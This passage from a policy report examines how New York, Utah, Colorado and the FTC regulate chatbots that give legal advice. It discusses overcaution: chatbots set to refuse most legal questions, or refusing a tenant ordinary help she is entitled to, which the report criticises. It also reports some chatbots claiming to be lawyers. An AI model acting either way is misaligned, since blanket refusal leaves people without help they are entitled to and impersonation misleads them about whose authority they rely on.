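The rules also reward worse designs, because a tool that gives only general information is legally safest, but people need answers that fit their own case. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026) reports that use of a Los Angeles court's traffic-ticket tool more than tripled after the court let it look up each person's ticket and offer options for that case. A family law chatbot that had no access to the facts of a case was only 60% accurate, too low for release. Higher use doesn't prove that the traffic tool's answers were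 better, but the comparison fits what tests of assistants have found about missing facts.

### New York's bill, before and after May

As first written, New York's bill would have stopped chatbots from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that amounted to practising law or another licensed profession without a licence, StateScoop reported. A Senate committee passed it 6–0 in February 2026. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, users could have sued for their losses, and for legal fees if the violation was wilful. A notice that the chatbot was not human would have been no defence.

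*New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), a Bloomberg Government opinion article, objected that courts would have to guess where lawful information ended and unlicensed practice began. Because of that uncertainty, operators would probably have set their chatbots to refuse most legal questions. A chatbot would then not have corrected the tenant who wrongly thinks her lease makes her pay for the television.

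The sponsors rewrote the bill on 26 May. The new text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would bar operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious member of a licensed profession in a way that would be illegal for a human. The law would treat every operator as knowing that a chatbot cannot lawfully practise. Users could no longer sue, but the state's attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day and would run a website for complaints.

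Operators would have to tell people that they are talking to a machine, but doing so would still not excuse impersonation. The notice would have to be in the language the chatbot is using and no smaller than any other text on the site.

Much of the commentary, including the Utah group's August draft, still describes the bill as a ban on legal advice. The amended version seems much narrower, although it does not define "impersonate". It would most obviously cover answers that open with phrases such as "As a lawyer", as a few did in the experiments by Schneiders and colleagues. An answer that wrongly tells the tenant to pay would probably be lawful if it claimed no qualification. It is also unclear how the bill would apply when a user types "act as my lawyer". Operators escape liability only if the user intentionally got round their terms or safeguards, and many people who type that phrase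 do not intend to.

The New York Senate sent S07263 to its Rules Committee on 5 June, four days after the Assembly had moved its own version towards a vote (LegiScan, *NY S07263*, 2025). If the bill doesn't pass by the end of 2026, when the two-year session ends, it has to start again. The chatbot law that New York's governor signed on 28 October is a different one, which restricts how companion chatbots may behave with people under 18 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

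In a similar case in medicine, Pennsylvania sued in 2026 over chatbots that it accused of posing as doctors. These measures would stop an assistant from claiming a professional's authority, which may make some people trust it less, but they would not make its answers more accurate.

### What a disclaimer buys

The Texas exemption requires a conspicuous warning, but it doesn't require a lawyer to work on the product, any testing, or a particular standard of accuracy. The law dates from 1999, although the Utah group calls it recent. That is long enough to study whether the exemption has hurt anyone, but the Utah draft cites no such study.

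Utah's proposal would exempt legal services provided through technology, including AI, if the user gets three conspicuous notices. The first must say that the tool is not a lawyer and does not provide the same service as one. The second must say that using the tool creates no attorney-client privilege, so the conversation is not confidential and could be disclosed in a lawsuit. The third must say that the tool can make mistakes and does not replace advice from a licensed person. The proposal does not limit the exemption to purpose-built legal tools, so ChatGPT could qualify. Customers would keep any other legal remedy they have.

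The second notice is too blunt for people representing themselves in court. The federal judges in *Warner* and *Morgan* protected such litigants' work with AI from disclosure to the other side. A litigant who believed the notice might hand over conversations she could have kept private.

The group had not decided whether to require a lawyer's involvement as well. It discussed the draft on 2 September. The rule would still need public comment before the court could adopt it. The judges may be receptive, since the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that in March the court seemed interested in an exemption for AI and open to including disclaimers. In *Interim Report on Regulatory Reform Progress*, Stiles and Fredrickson (2026) had promised the judges a final report in the summer or autumn.

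Disclaimers protect people only if they change what people do, and several experiments designed for other purposes suggest that they would change little. In the study by Schneiders and colleagues, people who knew which answers came from AI were no less willing to act on them than people who did not know. But the study tested only a label, not a warning about mistakes, which is stronger.

Most people have heard that AI makes mistakes, but Keating and Gosling's workshop participants seldom considered that its answers might be based on foreign or outdated law. A notice that the tool "can make mistakes" would not mention these risks.

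Someone who takes the warning seriously still has to work out which answers to doubt. The caseworkers in the trial by Gosciak and colleagues could not tell a good chatbot from a poor one. A chatbot can also contradict its own warning, as New York City's did.

A specific statement can work much better than a general warning. Furth-Matzkin's two sentences about Massachusetts law restored most misled tenants' confidence in their claims. Likewise, "This deadline applies in Texas, and other states have different ones" should help more because the reader can check it against something she knows. Neither Texas nor Utah's draft requires such a statement.

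The disclaimer's most certain benefit is that the company knows it may operate. That may help tenants indirectly if it persuades someone like Nori to keep a good deposit tool available.

### Utah's sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a trial in which a regulator lets approved organisations do something the rules normally forbid and monitors the results. Utah's Supreme Court opened one for legal services in August 2020. It admits companies with non-lawyer owners, and services in which software or unlicensed people do legal work.

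The evidence on harm looks reassuring at first. Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, report that by January 2024 approved organisations had provided 76,216 services and customers had made 14 complaints. Nine of the complaints, or one for every 8,468 services, alleged a harm that the regulator tracks. Auditors also examined services from some of the more innovative organisations three times and found no substantial harm.

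But almost none of this concerns AI. Lawyers, their employees, or form-filling software with a lawyer's involvement provided roughly four fifths of the services, and a lawyer had some part in the rest. The one organisation approved to work with little or no lawyer involvement never launched. The Utah group says the sandbox was ahead of its time, since no major chatbot was available to the public in 2020. When chatbots did arrive, their makers released them directly to consumers without asking anyone's permission.

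The complaint count would also miss the harm that matters most to people who misunderstand the law. The Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* lists three harms that count: getting a wrong or inappropriate legal result, buying a service the customer did not need, and failing to use their rights "through ignorance or bad advice". People harmed in the last way usually don't know it, so they have no reason to fill in the form.

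If one service in 20 had left the customer worse off, that would be about 3,800 services, and nine complaints would mean that about one harmed customer in 420 had complained. The audits make such a high rate less likely, but the complaints alone cannot rule it out. There is also nothing to compare the figures with, because nobody collects similar data on ordinary lawyers. Cornett and colleagues work for IAALS, the institute that designed the model for the sandbox, although they say openly that the data on quality are extremely limited.

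Supervision takes a lot of work. The sandbox usually had two full-time staff, a volunteer board that met monthly, and no technology specialists. Utah's separate Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has five staff and has supervised only three organisations since May 2024. It consulted therapists before approving an AI therapy app. The Utah group thinks this office, rather than a longer-lived sandbox, should help the court if a company ever seeks a licence for a fully automated legal service.

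### Colorado's promise not to prosecute

In September 2025, the Colorado office that regulates lawyers promised not to pursue providers of legal tools who meet certain conditions. ABA Journal called the policy the first of its kind. The state had initially considered an exemption, which would have been harder to reverse.

According to the Utah committee, providers need supervision by a lawyer or some other check on quality. They must say clearly that they are not licensed lawyers, explain what happens to users' information, and have users acknowledge the service's limits. Evidence of deception or of harm to customers ends the protection. The policy excludes matters involving imprisonment, juvenile detention, safety or custody, so it seems to cover a deposit dispute but not a criminal charge.

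Bednarz and colleagues recommend that other states consider such policies, which are quick to write and need no applications or permanent staff. They also acknowledge weaknesses. The regulator can withdraw its promise at any time and cannot bind its successors. Private parties can still sue, as Nippon Life has sued OpenAI in Illinois. In states that also treat unauthorized practice as a crime, the prosecutor would have to make the same promise. Developers might be no better off if each of the fifty states had a different policy.

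Colorado's condition on quality is the most useful one for a person who misunderstands the law, because it is the only one that concerns the answer itself. Its value depends on what counts as a check, since a lawyer who reads a list of prepared answers would miss the failure that matters, in which the tool accepts a user's mistake. Unlike a sandbox, the policy collects no data, so the regulator may never learn how often that happens.

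Bednarz and colleagues want policies to favour tools made for legal questions over general-purpose assistants, which they consider riskier. But Vals AI's test and New York City's chatbot both showed that this distinction is a poor guide to accuracy. Such policies would also leave out the assistants that most people already use.

In August 2025 the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) offered state courts three choices. They could permit vetted AI tools, set up sandboxes, or narrow the definition of unauthorized practice. The first choice is difficult because somebody has to vet the tools, and two staff in Utah struggled to vet a few dozen organisations. The third choice could mean regulating particular tasks, as England does with its six reserved activities. The Utah group rejected that approach for AI because it expected any list of tasks to go out of date too quickly.

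### The case against the "robot lawyer"

Consumer protection law applies whether or not a chatbot practises law. In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused DoNotPay of violating the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which the agency enforces. The company sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its documents and advice matched a human lawyer's, and had not hired lawyers to check them.

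According to the FTC, two other DoNotPay claims were false or misleading. The company said it could check a small business's website for breaches of federal and state law using only an email address. It also advertised a general subscription as including features that subscribers did not get.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The commissioners voted 5–0 to approve the final order on 16 January 2025. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000. It also had to write to everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 to warn them about the limits of its legal features, according to the FTC's page on the case. The company may no longer advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

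The order corrected the advertising but did not require the legal answers to be right. A company that gave equally bad advice without comparing itself to a lawyer would not have broken this rule. The order also does not ban the comparison permanently, and a company might now support it with a result like Vals AI's, in which AI products outscored lawyers. But a high score on professional research questions is weak evidence of how a product handles a customer who believes something false.

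The remedy also came late. Someone who dropped a good claim in 2021 because of bad advice would have received the warning in 2025, probably after the deadline to sue.

Markovich (2025), in *Scaling Justice*, argues that consumer protection and product liability law already provide strong safeguards, so licensing rules don't need to provide them too. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools for lawyers, published the article. Consumer law can be used against the largest companies. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. But individuals are badly placed to use it. The Utah group doubts that people who can't afford a lawyer could afford to sue over bad legal advice, and they would first have to discover that the advice was bad.

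### Limits that companies set themselves

OpenAI's usage policy prohibits "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional takes part. A tenant might well wonder whether asking about her own deposit breaks this rule. The rule seems to apply more to a business that sells ChatGPT's advice to others than to her, but a lay reader could read it either way.

OpenAI's models do give legal advice. In the test by Zhang, Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 often predicted how a person's case would end, though ChatGPT may be more cautious. Owens and colleagues collected Reddit accounts, nearly all about ChatGPT, and in most of them people had used AI to draft legal documents. Some people had been refused, so companies do apply some limits, though unevenly.

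Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has the same gap. Judge Rakoff relied on its disclaimer that it can't give legal advice, yet Heppner had used it to work out his defence against a fraud charge. These limits may also be weakening. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* found that popular chatbots now recommend a lawyer less often than they used to.

If OpenAI strictly enforced its policy as worded, ChatGPT would have to refuse to help the tenant with the ruined television, whose landlord owes her the money. Without strict enforcement, the policy mainly gives the company something to cite in court. A narrower limit would be more useful. For example, an assistant could decline to state a deadline until it knows the user's state, but still explain everything else. Companies can adopt or drop such a rule without any change in the law.

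### Who answers for a wrong answer

The main argument for strict rules is that customers cannot see some mistakes. A tenant can tell whether a plumber has stopped a leak, but not whether advice to pay for the television was right. Licensing checks advisers beforehand and gives clients someone to hold responsible. A court can discipline a lawyer, and a client can sue for negligence, in which case an insurer may pay. A chatbot user has no such recourse, and the company usually states in its terms that she should not rely on the answers.

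Some of this protection is weaker than it sounds, because most American states do not require lawyers to carry insurance, and clients often fail to notice their lawyers' mistakes too. A stronger objection is that it covers only people who have a lawyer. Bednarz and colleagues estimate that each American lawyer would have to increase their free work from about 30 hours a year to more than 900 to give every household with a legal problem even some help.

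Many chatbot users, though, would still have some help without a chatbot, since nearly all of those in JUSTICE's British survey also used other sources. Looser rules could leave people worse off if a free, confident answer persuades them not to call an adviser.

England and Wales are a partial test of looser rules. Anyone there may charge for general legal advice, yet half the people with a problem in Ames and colleagues' survey went no further than self-help. So allowing unlicensed advice does not by itself produce enough of it. Bednarz and colleagues concede that serving poorer customers may not be profitable, and also want public money for legal aid and court tools. The English rules don't seem to make assistants more accurate either. In the test by Curran and colleagues, the models made more errors about London than about Los Angeles, where the licensing rules are much stricter.

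Lawyers gain from the ban, which is a reason to distrust their warnings. Bednarz and colleagues cite research by the law professors Nora Freeman Engstrom and James Stone on American motoring clubs, which once handled tens of thousands of legal claims a year for their members. Bar associations drove the clubs out of this work during the Depression, without documented evidence that members had been harmed. But technology companies and their investors gain from loosening the rules, as Bednarz and colleagues acknowledge, so we can't tell from who profits whether tenants would get better answers.

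A regulator could test each large assistant every few months with a few hundred questions that contain common legal mistakes, mixed with questions from people who have the law right. Publishing the scores by company would warn users better than a standard disclaimer does and give developers a reason to fix the errors. Passing the test could also be a condition of an exemption like the one Utah proposes, though the state would need to run the test for small charities. Testing would not depend on customers noticing that they had lost something, and it could start before a court decides whether software can practise law.
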